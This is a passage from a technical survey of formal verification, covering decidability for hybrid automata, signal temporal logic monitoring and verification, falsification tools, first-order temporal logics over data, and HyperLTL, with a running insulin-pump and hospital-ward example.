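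Pushdown systems meet both conditions, as do some restricted models with several stacks or counters. Two stacks can simulate a Turing machine's tape, but LTL is still decidable for concurrent recursive programs if the number of switches between stacks is bounded. To and Libkin also show that the second condition is unnecessary for formulas whose only temporal operators are strict versions of F and G, which ignore the present moment.

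### Continuous variables

A hybrid automaton is a finite automaton with continuous variables that follow differential equations or inclusions in each state. Unlike clocks, which all advance at the same rate, these variables can model quantities such as glucose, insulin and line pressure. Reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, so researchers have looked for restrictions that make it decidable.

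"What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?" (Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya, 1998) gives the best-known decidability boundary for hybrid automata. In a rectangular automaton, each location gives every variable an interval of possible rates, and conditions compare single variables with constants. For example, glucose might rise by 1 to 2 units a minute while the pump is idle and fall by 1 to 3 during a dose. The automaton is initialised if it resets a variable whenever a transition changes that variable's rate interval. For initialised rectangular automata, reachability is PSPACE-complete, as it is for timed automata.

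The proof translates them into timed automata. It turns a variable that grows at rate 2 into a clock by halving the constants the variable is compared with. It replaces a variable whose rate lies between 1 and 3 with two variables, one tracking its lowest possible value and one tracking its highest. The translation preserves the possible sequences of labels, so it also works for LTL.

The reset condition excludes the obvious model of the pump, because a patient's glucose level does not jump to a new value when a dose starts. Dropping the condition for a single variable makes reachability undecidable, even if all the other variables are clocks.

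A timed automaton can store a number n in a clock x. A second clock, y, restarts every minute, and x reads 2⁻ⁿ at each restart. To preserve this value, the automaton resets x whenever x reaches 1. If x reads v at the start of a minute, it reaches 1 with v minutes left, so it reads v again at the end.

Subtracting one from n means doubling v, which takes a variable z with two rates:

1. When x reaches 1, the automaton resets z and lets it grow at rate 2. At the end of the minute, z is 2v.
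2. In the next minute, z grows at rate 1. When it reaches 1, the automaton resets x, so x reads 2v at the end of that minute.

To add one to n, the automaton guesses half of v and checks that doubling the guess gives v. It detects n = 0 by checking that x is 1. Another clock can store a second number, so the automaton can simulate a two-counter machine. It fails to be initialised only because z changes from rate 2 to rate 1 without a reset.

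O-minimal hybrid systems, which Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry introduced in 2000, let variables follow a much wider range of curves, including some solutions of linear differential equations, but every transition must reset all the continuous variables to values that do not depend on the old ones. The curves and conditions must also come from a mathematical theory in which every definable set of real numbers is a finite union of points and intervals, which rules out endless oscillation, for example. Such systems always reduce to a finite graph, but computing it requires an algorithm for deciding statements in the theory.

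### Systems that can change mode at any time

A third approach tracks the values of continuous variables but has no finite control. In a constant-rate multi-mode system, each mode changes every variable at a fixed rate, and a controller can switch between any two modes at any time. In *Verifying linear temporal specifications of constant-rate multi-mode systems*, Blondin, Offtermatt and Sansfaçon-Buchanan (2023) ask whether some schedule of modes satisfies an LTL formula. The formula's atomic propositions are zones, which are convex regions with flat sides, and its temporal operators are F, G and U.

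Each of the 56 classified fragments of this logic is P-complete, NP-complete or undecidable. Deciding whether a controller can keep the variables in a safe zone forever takes polynomial time, even if it must also visit several other zones infinitely often. It is NP-complete to decide whether a controller can satisfy formulas built from F ("eventually") and "and", such as a requirement to visit every zone on a list at least once.

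That resembles the result of Bauland and colleagues for finite graphs, where F with "and" is also NP-hard. But G with "or", which they found easy on finite graphs, is undecidable here, as is U on its own. The proof encodes Petri nets that can test a place for zero. So a restriction on the formula that makes checking easy on one kind of model may not help on another.

### Finite abstractions and what they preserve

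When a model is too large or no algorithm can check it, an engineer can check a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the original. In *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994), Clarke, Grumberg and Long replace each variable's values with a few abstract ones. Glucose levels, for example, could become "low", "normal" or "high". The abstract model has a transition between two abstract states whenever the full model has one between any of the states they represent.

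Every run of the full model then has a counterpart in the abstract model, which is said to simulate the full one. LTL formulas that hold in the abstract model therefore hold in the full model, as with any over-approximation. The same is true of CTL* formulas that use only the quantifier A when written with negations only on basic facts. Clarke, Grumberg and Long built abstract models directly from a program's text, without first constructing the full state graph. They combined this with symbolic model checking to verify a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

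A formula that fails in the abstract model may still hold in the full one. Suppose glucose always recovers from a low level, but gradually. A rise from 60 to 61 gives the abstract state "low" a transition to itself, so the abstract model has a run on which glucose stays low forever. G(low → F normal) fails in the abstract model, although the full model satisfies it.

Formulas with E can also be true of the abstract model but false of the real system, as with the reset that existed only in the model. Suppose a patient can recover from a glucose level of 65 but not from 30. Both levels count as "low" in the abstract model, which has a transition from "low" to "normal", so AG EF normal can be true of the model but false of the patient.

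Preserving all of CTL* requires a bisimulation, in which each model can match every step of the other. If "low" has a transition to "normal", every low state in the full model must have a transition to a normal state. The engineer could split "low" into smaller bands, but each split may require others, and for an infinite model the process may never end. It ends for o-minimal systems and for timed automata, whose clock regions form a bisimulation if the exact length of each delay is ignored. Initialised rectangular automata need not have a finite bisimulation, even though LTL is decidable on them. For finite programs, Clarke, Grumberg and Long used an even stricter condition to preserve CTL*, but found that it generally allows very little simplification.

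An abstract model can also keep a call stack. SLAM, a tool for checking Windows device drivers, turns a C program into a Boolean program with the same procedures. Each Boolean variable records whether a chosen condition on the original data is true. When the checker finds a violation, SLAM tests whether the original program can produce it. If not, SLAM adds conditions that rule out the false counterexample and checks again. This loop can prove a property of a program with unbounded data, but it may run forever because the general problem is undecidable.

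## Signal temporal logic: cheap to monitor, hard to verify

A hybrid automaton for the pump produces glucose curves, and signal temporal logic (STL) states requirements about those curves directly. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, Maler and Nickovic (2004) started from a bounded fragment of MITL and added conditions that turn real-valued signals into true-or-false values. They designed the logic to check recorded signals. Nickovic's thesis describes monitoring as a lighter alternative to verification, which remained very difficult for non-trivial continuous systems.

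STL formulas combine comparisons such as glucose ≥ 70 with "not", "and" and a timed "until". The until formula φ U[a,b] ψ is true at time t if ψ is true at some moment between t + a and t + b, and φ is true from t up to that moment. F[a,b] and G[a,b] mean "at some moment" and "at every moment" in the same interval. Times below are in minutes unless stated otherwise.

### Robustness

A curve either satisfies or violates a formula, but an engineer may also want to know by how much. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) measures this with a number called robustness, an idea it credits to earlier work by Fainekos and Pappas, among others. The following rules compute robustness, starting with the smallest subformulas and working up.

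| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest robustness of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest robustness of φ between t + a and t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the highest value, over all t′ between t + a and t + b, of the smaller of two numbers: the robustness of ψ at t′, and the lowest robustness of φ from t to t′ |

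The formula G[0,1440] (glucose ≥ 70) requires glucose to stay at or above 70 for 24 hours. If the lowest value on a day's curve is 76, the robustness is 76 − 70 = 6.

A nested formula can tolerate short dips. G[0,1440] F[0,15] (glucose ≥ 70) means that glucose never stays below 70 for a full 15 minutes. Suppose glucose stays at 80 or more except for one dip, in which it falls by 1 a minute to 66 and then rises at the same rate. It is below 70 for eight minutes, so the first formula has robustness −4. For the nested formula, the worst 15-minute window is centred on the lowest point, and glucose is 73.5 at both ends, so the robustness is 3.5.

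A formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if it is negative. If the robustness is zero, the formula may be either. Donzé and colleagues also prove that if a curve satisfies a formula with robustness r, so does every curve that always stays less than r away from it. So if the glucose sensor's error is always below 3.5, the patient's real glucose also satisfies the nested formula.

### Monitoring a recorded curve

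The monitoring algorithm computes a whole robustness curve for each subformula, starting with the smallest. "Not" and "and" are simple, but F[0,15] requires the maximum over a moving window. With one reading per second, each 15-minute window contains about 900 readings. Scanning every window separately would take about 78 million comparisons for a one-day log.

Donzé and colleagues avoid this by adapting an algorithm by Daniel Lemire, which keeps a list of the readings that could still become the maximum. When a new reading arrives, the algorithm removes every listed reading that is no higher, because the new one will stay in the window longer. It also removes the first reading on the list once that reading leaves the window. The first remaining reading is then always the highest in the window. Each reading joins and leaves the list at most once, so a day's log takes at most about 173,000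 comparisons, however long the window is. G works the same way with the minimum. A timed "until" reduces to simpler operators because φ U[a,b] ψ has the same robustness as F[a,b] ψ ∧ G[0,a] (φ U ψ).

The total time is O(|φ| × dʰ × |w|), where |w| is the number of readings, |φ| is the size of the formula, h is the nesting depth of its "and" and "until" operators, and d is a constant. For a fixed formula, this is linear in the length of the recording. The exponential factor appears because the minimum of two curves can have a corner where they cross, so a robustness curve may need more points than the curves it comes from. Donzé and colleagues construct a family of formulas in which each further level of nesting doubles the number of points.

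Donzé and colleagues also tested random formulas with depths of up to 20. Some robustness curves had more than 10,000 times as many points as the original signal, and others had a hundredth as many. The researchers doubt that people write deeply nested specifications, since they are hard to understand, but left open whether the growth occurs in practice. Their program took about 2.5 seconds to evaluate a formula of size 50 on 100,000 readings. For a single timed "until" on a signal of that length, it took 0.23 seconds, while a competing tool took more than eight minutes.

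STL compares signals with constants, so it cannot directly require that glucose never fall more than 30 below its level at the start of a dose. A "freeze" operator can store that starting level so that later readings can be compared with it. Earlier monitoring algorithms for such operators were intractable, but Ghorbel and Prabhu (2024), in *Fast and Scalable Monitoring for Value-Freeze Operator augmented Signal Temporal Logic*, give a tractable one for independent freeze operators. For n readings, its running time grows as n log n on most practical recordings and as n² at worst. It handles recordings with 100,000 readings.

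### Monitoring while the system runs

The algorithm of Donzé and colleagues needs the complete recording. An online monitor has only part of the recording, so it can only give a range for the final robustness. If the lowest glucose value in the first ten hours is 76, the robustness of the 24-hour requirement will be at most 6. If glucose cannot physically fall below 20, the robustness will be at least −50. Once glucose reaches 68, the upper limit drops to −2 and the violation is certain, as with the bad prefixes that LTL monitors detect.

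The nested formula takes longer to refute because when glucose falls below 70, the monitor has to wait up to 15 minutes to see whether it recovers. Every operator with a bounded interval adds such a delay, and the whole formula depends on 1,455 minutes of data. An alarm that must sound before the patient is harmed therefore needs either a stricter formula or a prediction of future glucose levels.

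Such a prediction requires a model. In *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, Lercher and Althoff apply online monitoring techniques to sets of possible states and use four truth values instead of two.

### Why one good run proves little about the model

If Monday's glucose curve satisfies the specification with a robustness of 6, so does every curve that stays within 6 of it at every moment. This gives no guarantee about Tuesday's curve if the patient skips lunch and glucose is 40 lower by mid-afternoon.

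Simulated runs can yield a proof if the engineer also knows how far apart two runs can drift. Suppose the only uncertainty is the starting glucose level, which lies between 100 and 140, and the equations guarantee that two runs never get further apart than they were at the start. Five simulations, starting at 104, 112, 120, 128 and 136, then ensure that every possible run stays within 4 of a simulated one. If each simulation has robustness above 4, every run satisfies the formula. The proof depends on the bound on drift, which monitoring cannot provide. With ten uncertain quantities, the same grid would need 5¹⁰ simulations, or almost ten million.

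### Verifying all behaviours

STL with unbounded intervals can require that a hybrid automaton never enter a given state, so STL verification inherits the undecidability of hybrid reachability. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that verification is undecidable in general even for time-bounded formulas and systems with linear differential equations, because nobody can compute the exact set of reachable states. They expect undecidable cases to be rare, since these arise only if that set lies exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula.

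Engineers therefore use methods with narrower guarantees.

| Method | Model required | What follows if the search for violations is complete and finds none |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solving | equations | no violation within the chosen limits on time and on the number of changes |
| Reachable sets | equations | no violation up to the time limit |
| Mixed-integer programming | linear equations in discrete time | no violation at the chosen time steps |
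| Falsification | a simulator | nothing, because the search is never complete |

### Bounded checking with SMT solvers

In 2019, Bae and Lee published the first method for checking general STL properties with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. Their group has extended the method, most recently in a 2025 paper. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* gives an overview.

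The method divides a run at the moments when some part of the STL formula becomes true or false. It then rewrites the formula so that each part depends on only one segment of the run. This gives a linear arithmetic formula whose unknowns include the times of the changes. This formula and the model's equations have a common solution exactly when some run within the limits violates the requirement. Solvers can decide this precisely for simple dynamics but must approximate for general differential equations.

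The check needs a separate limit, N, on the number of changes. Glucose can cross the 70 threshold eleven times in a day while the pump stays in the same state, and a check with N = 10 would miss a violation that requires all eleven crossings. In its experiments, the group allowed an hour for each check and set N to 20 for linear models, 10 for polynomial models and 5 for models with more general differential equations. Five changes are very few for a controller that acts every few minutes.

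The group's tool, STLmc, can also require the robustness to exceed a threshold. For a threshold of 2, it tightens glucose ≥ 70 to glucose ≥ 72. The result still holds if disturbances shift the curve by less than 2.

### Reachable sets

A second method computes, for each short time interval, a set that contains every state the system could be in. In *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues translate the STL formula into one about these sets. If the sets satisfy the translated formula, every run of the model satisfies the original. In their example, a car must keep its speed at or above 10 until it crosses a junction, which it must do within two seconds. Computing the sets took 3.8 seconds, and checking the formula took another 0.15.

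The sets do not record which state at one moment leads to which state at the next. Suppose a patient's glucose must either stay above 100 for the first hour or fall below 100 during the second. If some runs satisfy only the first condition and the rest satisfy only the second, every run meets the requirement, but a check on the sets alone fails because neither condition holds for all runs.

Kochdumper and Bak solve this by giving each uncertain starting value and input a coordinate between −1 and 1. Each point in the resulting cube stands for one run, up to a known error. For each basic condition, the verifier computes which part of the cube might violate it. A disjunction fails only where both halves fail, so the verifier intersects their unsafe regions. For a conjunction, it takes the union. If the final region is empty, the requirement holds. Otherwise the verifier searches for a definite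 counterexample, and if it finds none, it halves the time step and tries again. The procedure always ends except in the undecidable boundary cases.

Kochdumper and Bak tested the verifier on six linear systems, with one true and one false requirement for each. It answered all twelve cases correctly, each in under a minute, including those for a heat-flow model with 1,000 variables. On a much smaller system, it took 0.25 seconds, while the SMT tool took 1,462 seconds. The method of Roehm and colleagues failed to prove any of the true requirements.

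Nonlinear systems are harder to verify because their reachable sets can have curved boundaries, which complicates testing whether an unsafe region is empty. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) computes these sets incrementally. If no equations are available, *pacSTL* (2025) estimates the sets from data. It guarantees, at a given level of confidence, that the sets contain a new run with at least a given probability. The same probability and confidence level apply to the STL verdict. Engineers can change the specification and reuse the same sets.

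### Planning with mixed-integer programs

STL can also specify a controller's goal. In 2014 Raman, Donzé and colleagues combined STL with model predictive control, in which a controller plans over a limited horizon, carries out the first step and plans again. They translated the formula into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Suppose the pump plans a day in five-minute steps and must never leave glucose below 70 for 15 minutes. Each step t has a variable zₜ that is 0 or 1, and the constraint

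glucoseₜ ≥ 70 − 1000 × (1 − zₜ)

forces glucose to be at least 70 whenever zₜ is 1. A 15-minute window contains four readings, so the program also requires zₜ + zₜ₊₁ + zₜ₊₂ + zₜ₊₃ ≥ 1 for every t. With 288 steps, there are about 5 × 10⁸⁶ ways to choose the zₜ, although solvers can usually rule out most of them without trying them. The stricter requirement that glucose never fall below 70 needs no such variables, because it consists of 288 ordinary inequalities. As with LTL, the choices come from "or" and "eventually".

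No encoding can avoid this difficulty in general, because the planning problem is NP-hard. 3SAT can be encoded using a controller that sets a signal u to any value between 0 and 1 at each step, where u ≥ 0.5 at step i means that the variable xᵢ is true. The clause "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₄ is true" becomes an STL condition on steps 1, 2 and 4. A plan that satisfies all the clauses exists exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution, so planning is NP-hard even when the controlled system has no dynamics.

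A plan satisfies the formula only at the chosen steps and only if the model predicts the patient correctly. The same technique can verify a fixed controller by having the solver search for disturbances that make the formula false. If the solver proves that none exist, the requirement holds at every step up to the horizon.

### Falsification

Many systems have no usable equations. Sato and coauthors (2024) note that this lack of models in the car industry has encouraged methods that give up comprehensive guarantees. One such method, falsification, runs a simulator, computes the robustness of the result and changes the inputs to lower the robustness. A run with negative robustness is a counterexample, but as Roehm and colleagues stress, a search that finds none does not prove that the system meets the requirement.

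Robustness can be a poor guide for the search if a formula combines different units. In a requirement on engine speed and road speed, a margin of 500 revolutions per minute counts as much larger than a margin of 20 kilometres per hour, so the minimum of the two may not reflect any progress on engine speed. The tool ForeSee avoids comparing the two margins by choosing which part of the formula to try to falsify.

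ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that analyse continuous and hybrid systems. Eight tools took part in its 2026 falsification category, but *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) lists only two in the category for verifying systems with linear dynamics. In the falsification category, whose results Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, each tool had ten trials per requirement, usually with at most 1,500 simulations per trial.

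One requirement was that a car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. When all tools had to use the same restricted form of input, random search found no violation in ten trials totalling 15,000 simulations. GLLMPro, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs, found one in the first simulation of every trial. The random search results support an upper bound of about 1 in 5,000 on the share of violating inputs, at 95 per cent confidence. That bound may well be correct, but it does not prevent a driver or an AI controller from choosing one of the rare violating inputs.

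The benchmarks also include neural-network controllers. One of them must bring a levitating magnet close to a target position within two seconds of any disturbance and keep it there for one second. With the restricted inputs, even random search found violations in all ten trials. When the organisers allowed a slightly larger error, random search found violations in four trials and GLLMPro in all ten. ConBO-LS, which uses Bayesian optimisation and spreads its 1,500 simulations over all the requirements for a model, found none, so an engineer who had used only ConBO-LS might have concluded that the controller was safe.

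No tool found a violation for a steam condenser that is controlled by a recurrent neural network and must keep its pressure between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. Part-X, the only method in the competition that gives statistical bounds, estimated with 95 per cent confidence that at most 27 in a million of the restricted inputs violate the requirement. However, a low estimate from Part-X does not rule out violations. For a requirement on the distance between two cars in a line of five, it found no violation and reported a share of zero, which can be a small share rounded down, while ForeSee and another tool, CRLFal, each found violations in eight of ten trials. The condenser's controller may therefore be safe, or its violations may be too rare for any of the tools to have found.

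## Quantifying over data and over several runs

A hospital that admits new patients every day may want to require that no patient ever receives another patient's dose. If gives(x, y) means that patient x is receiving a dose prescribed for patient y, the requirement is

G ∀x ∀y (gives(x, y) → x = y).

For a fixed list of 20 patients, this expands into 400 conditions in ordinary LTL. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) shows by reduction to LTL that model checking for its version of first-order LTL is in EXPSPACE. If the number of patients has no limit, no finite expansion exists.

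### A machine's tape in the patient records

Suppose each patient's record contains a status and the number of the next patient in a queue. The ward's software moves back and forth along the queue and changes the statuses according to fixed rules. It therefore simulates a Turing machine, with the patient records as memory cells. When it reaches the end of the queue, it admits a new patient with an unused number, so it never runs out of cells. The software reaches a state labelled "halt" exactly when the Turing machine halts, so no algorithm can check G ¬halt for all such software.

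*Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues, 2012) proved that checking even formulas like G ¬halt is undecidable for processes that update a database and receive new values from outside. G ¬halt has no quantifiers, so the difficulty comes entirely from the data in the model.

First-order LTL formulas can also describe the machine without a model, which makes satisfiability undecidable. Most of the rules concern one record at a time, such as "if the machine is reading x and x has status 0, x has status 1 at the next step". But the queue also has to keep its order. If next(x, y) means that y follows x, the formula for this is

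∀x ∀y (next(x, y) → G next(x, y)).

Without this rule, the order of the cells could change at every step and scramble the tape.

### One free variable under each temporal operator

Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2000) introduced the monodic fragment in *Decidable fragment of first-order temporal logics*. In this fragment, a subformula that begins with a temporal operator may have at most one free variable, meaning a variable that no quantifier inside the subformula binds. This excludes the rule about the queue, because G next(x, y) has two free variables. The requirement G ∀x (due(x) → F dosed(x)) is monodic because F dosed(x) has only one. The fragment cannot directly express lasting relationships between two people, such as "the same nurse looks after a patient until discharge".

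Monodic formulas still include all of first-order logic, for which satisfiability is undecidable. *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* therefore recommends restricting the first-order part too, for example to predicates with a single argument. If equality is added, generally no algorithm can even list all the valid monodic formulas. The requirement about wrong doses is monodic but uses equality, so an engineer would have to replace it with G ∀x ¬misdosed(x) and ensure that the model sets the label misdosed correctly.

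Other small additions can also make a logic undecidable. Hampson and Kurucz, in *Undecidable propositional bimodal logics and one-variable first-order linear temporal logics with counting*, found that adding counting can make even one-variable first-order linear temporal logic undecidable. Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2002), in *Decidable and undecidable fragments of first-order branching temporal logics*, proved that first-order CTL* is undecidable even with only one variable.

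The decidability results for monodic formulas concern satisfiability. An engineer who can describe the system in the monodic fragment can use them to check whether that description implies the requirement. This does not work for the queue software, because its description needs the excluded rule.

### Remembering one value

Freeze LTL restricts how many values a formula can remember. Demri and Lazić, in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, interpret it over data words, which are sequences of events that each carry a value, such as a patient number. Formulas can compare these values only for equality. The operator ↓ stores the current value in a register, and ↑ tests whether the current value equals the stored one. If each injection comes immediately after the preparation of the dose, the requirement about wrong doses becomes

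G(prepare → ↓ X(inject → ↑)).

With one register, satisfiability over finite data words is decidable but has non-primitive recursive complexity, like MTL over finite timed words and for a similar reason. To simulate a counter, a run can give each increment a new value and the matching decrement the same value. A formula can require every increment to have a matching decrement before the next test for zero, but it cannot refer to earlier positions to require that every decrement had a matching increment. An unmatched decrement has the same effect as an earlier erroneous increase in the counter, so the formula can describe only a machine whose counters may increase by mistake.

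Adding past operators or a second register removes these errors and makes satisfiability undecidable. Satisfiability is also undecidable over infinite data words, even with one register and no past operators. *Alternating register automata on finite words and trees* (2012) shows that over finite words, satisfiability for one-register formulas remains decidable when two quantifiers are added, "for every value so far" and "for some later value".

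These results also apply to model checking, because LTL can describe a finite graph whose events carry arbitrary patient numbers. A checker can then test whether that description and the negated requirement are satisfiable together.

### A ward with at most k patients

The queue software needs unlimited storage, but a ward with k beds does not, however many patients it admits over the years. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues call a system state-bounded if its database never holds more than some fixed number of different values at once. A single run may still contain infinitely many values.

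Such a ward has infinitely many states, because the patient in a given bed could have any number. But if the software uses the numbers only as names, and never calculates with them or compares their size, patient 17 and patient 4,012 are interchangeable. A checker can then use a finite set of numbers and reuse discharged patients' numbers for new patients.

In *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013) calculate how many numbers are enough to check specifications in a version of CTL with quantifiers. Suppose the ward starts empty and never has more than k patients. At each step, the staff can admit or discharge one patient, and the pump's controller can give one patient a dose prescribed for another. Together, these two actions name at most three patients.

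- For AG ∀x ∀y (gives(x, y) → x = y), k + 3 numbers are enough, because the formula never follows a patient from one state to the next.
- For AG ∀x (due(x) → AF dosed(x)), 2k + 3 are enough. This formula follows patients over time, and a transition can involve up to k patients before it and k different ones after it.

A formula with more than three variables may need a few more numbers in the second case, because its variables can still refer to patients who have left.

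For k = 20, the two totals are 23 and 43. If we count only which patients are present and which of three statuses each has, 23 numbers give about 7 × 10¹³ states and 43 give about 5 × 10²¹. Most of these states differ only in the patients' names. Merging states that are identical up to renaming would leave 1,771, but the checker could no longer follow an individual patient.

In general, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete in the combined size of the finite domain, the description of the database and its actions, and the formula. Belardinelli and colleagues prove hardness by storing a Turing machine's tape in a relation, with each cell's address in binary. A relation with 20 columns for the address and one for the symbol can hold about a million cells.

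The recycling method fails for a hospital that issues patient numbers in increasing order, because the software then does more than compare them for equality. Such a hospital never reuses a number after its patient leaves. A finite abstraction has to reuse numbers, so it violates a formula that forbids reuse, even though the hospital satisfies that formula.

Bagheri Hariri and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether a system is state-bounded. They give a sufficient condition that a program can test, which roughly forbids any cycle of rules that creates new values from feeding a cycle that keeps them. An engineer can also build the limit into the design by giving the database exactly k bed records. If the ward has no limit, a checker can still search the states with at most 20 patients. Any violation of the wrong-dose requirement that it finds is real, but if it finds none,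 a ward with 21 patients could still violate the requirement.

### Why first-order LTL is harder here than first-order CTL

*Verification and Monitoring for First-Order LTL with Persistence-Preserving Quantification* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) reports that on state-bounded systems, model checking is decidable for the first-order µ-calculus, which includes first-order CTL, but not for first-order LTL.

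Data words help to explain the difference. A database that holds one patient number at a time is state-bounded, and its runs can include every data word. First-order LTL can therefore express the one-register formulas that are undecidable over infinite data words. An LTL formula can impose conditions on every patient in the same run, and the conditions on patients who have left can accumulate without limit. In CTL, each path quantifier starts a new path, so checking a formula requires tracking only as many patients as the formula has variables.

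Calvanese and colleagues restore decidability with LTL-FOp, in which quantifiers range only over objects that persist along the run. LTL-FOp can express the requirement that patients who stay in the ward get the doses they are due, but not requirements that track a patient through discharge and readmission.

### Data with arithmetic

If the software adds up doses, it no longer treats values as interchangeable names, because renaming 8 to 9 would make 5 + 3 = 8 false. With unrestricted arithmetic, the software can also simulate a two-counter machine, so checking becomes undecidable again.

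*Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Dynamic Systems with Arithmetic* (Felli, Montali and Winkler, 2022) identifies a property called finite summary, which guarantees that a system with linear arithmetic has a faithful finite abstraction. For systems with this property, an algorithm can decide whether some finite run satisfies a linear-time formula. Several earlier decidability conditions are special cases of finite summary. A system also has the property if it divides in a suitable way into smaller systems that have it, so an engineer may be able to analyse the dose calculation and the admission process separately.

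*Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Processes Modulo Theories via Covers and Automata* (2023) extends this approach to rules that combine arithmetic with database queries, such as "give the dose if it is below the limit in the patient's record". *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (2026) addresses monitoring black-box systems while they run. Existing tools cover less than the theory. According to *On the Marriage of Theory and Practice in Data-Aware Business Processes* (2025), the tool VERIFAS checks a fragment of first-order LTL, but only for specific classes of processes.

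### Comparing runs by self-composition

HyperLTL has quantifiers over whole runs instead of patients. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced it to express security policies such as non-interference. Each formula begins with quantifiers over runs, followed by an LTL formula in which every proposition carries the name of a run. For example,

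∀π ∀π′ ((fast_π ↔ fast_π′) → G(light_π ↔ light_π′))

means that if two runs start with the same visible speed setting, their status lights always match, whatever the patients' diagnoses. This policy is a form of observational determinism.

To check it, the algorithm runs two copies of the model side by side. Each state of the combined model is a pair of pump states and carries the labels of both, so the part after the quantifiers is an ordinary LTL formula about pairs. Using two copies squares the number of states, so the three-state pump has nine pairs. This construction, called self-composition, works for any formula whose quantifiers are all ∀ or all ∃. For a fixed formula, checking stays in NL, as for LTL.

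Some policies need more copies. Clarkson and colleagues express the policy that a deterministic system may leak at most n bits about a uniformly distributed secret. The system violates this policy if 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same visible inputs all have different visible outputs. Checking a three-bit limit therefore takes nine copies, or 19,683 combined states for the pump, and checking a ten-bit limit takes 1,025 copies.

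### Why each alternation adds an exponential

Observational determinism is too strict for a pump whose light sometimes flickers at random, because two runs can differ without revealing anything. Generalised noninterference allows such differences. For any two runs π and π′, it requires a third run π″ with the diagnosis from π and the visible behaviour of π′. Someone who watches the light in π′ therefore cannot rule out the diagnosis in π.

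This formula has the form ∀π ∀π′ ∃π″, so its quantifiers alternate once. The checker first builds an automaton that reads π and π′ and guesses π″ step by step. It then checks whether this automaton accepts every pair of runs, which the standard method does by complementing the automaton. Negating the formula first, as for LTL, does not avoid complementation. The negation has the form ∃π ∃π′ ∀π″, and an automaton can handle ∀ only as "not ∃ not", which again requires a complement.

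The automaton contains a copy of the model, since π″ has to be one of the model's runs. Its complement can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the model as well as the formula. If the part for the formula has two states, the three-state pump gives an automaton with six states. Ignoring constants, the bound for its complement is 6⁶, or 46,656 states. For a model with 1,000 states, the bound is about 10⁶⁶⁰².

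Each further quantifier alternation requires complementing the automaton again, which adds another exponential. For a fixed formula whose alternations are all in the opening quantifiers, the memory needed grows with the size of the model as follows.

| Alternations | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | logarithmic (NL) | ∀∀ |
| 1 | polynomial (PSPACE) | ∀∀∃ |
| 2 | exponential (EXPSPACE) | ∀∃∀ |
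| 3 | doubly exponential | ∀∃∀∃ |

Checking a formula with one quantifier alternation needs only polynomial memory because the checker can generate the complement piece by piece. HyperLTL model checking is non-elementary because no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the memory needed for every number of alternations.

The problem is this hard even for a tiny model. Clarkson and colleagues use one with two states, "on" and "off", and transitions from each state to both. Any sequence of on and off is a run, so quantifying over runs amounts to quantifying over sets of moments. Deciding whether a formula with alternating quantifiers over such sets is satisfiable was already known to be non-elementary.

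Simplifying the structure of a system's graph helps more than reducing its size. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), checking a fixed formula is in PSPACE on acyclic graphs and needs only logarithmic memory on trees, however many quantifier alternations the formula has. Clarkson and colleagues knew of no security policy with more than one alternation. Satisfiability is harder, and *HyperLTL Satisfiability is Σ₁¹-complete* (2021) shows that it is highly undecidable.

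Alternation also affects which world models are safe to use. If an over-approximating model satisfies observational determinism, so does the real pump, because its runs are among the model's runs. This inference fails for generalised noninterference, because the third run that hides the diagnosis may exist only in the model.

### From ten states to current tools

Clarkson and colleagues' prototype checked three security policies on models with up to ten states in about ten seconds or less, but could not handle models of around 1,000 states. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) describes later tools. MCHyper handles formulas without quantifier alternation and needs the user to supply witnesses for existential quantifiers. AutoHyper handles any sequence of quantifiers, but builds the whole model and all the intermediate automata.

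*OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) keeps AutoHyper's algorithm but splits the automata into parts, shrinks them and complements them with a newer program. On 120 published benchmarks, it improved on earlier explicit-state checking, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Symbolic tools that search only up to a fixed depth still handled larger cases when the property had a short counterexample.

### Probabilities across runs

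Generalised noninterference does not depend on how likely each run is. Suppose the light flickers in 1 per cent of steps for one diagnosis and in 50 per cent for another. Every pattern of flickering is possible with both diagnoses, so the policy holds, but anyone who watches the light for a while can guess the diagnosis.

*HyperPCTL* (2018) extends PCTL so that a formula can compare probabilities from different starting states. For example, a formula can require the light to flicker with the same probability whichever diagnosis the patient has. An algorithm can check such formulas on Markov chains, although the problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of quantifiers.

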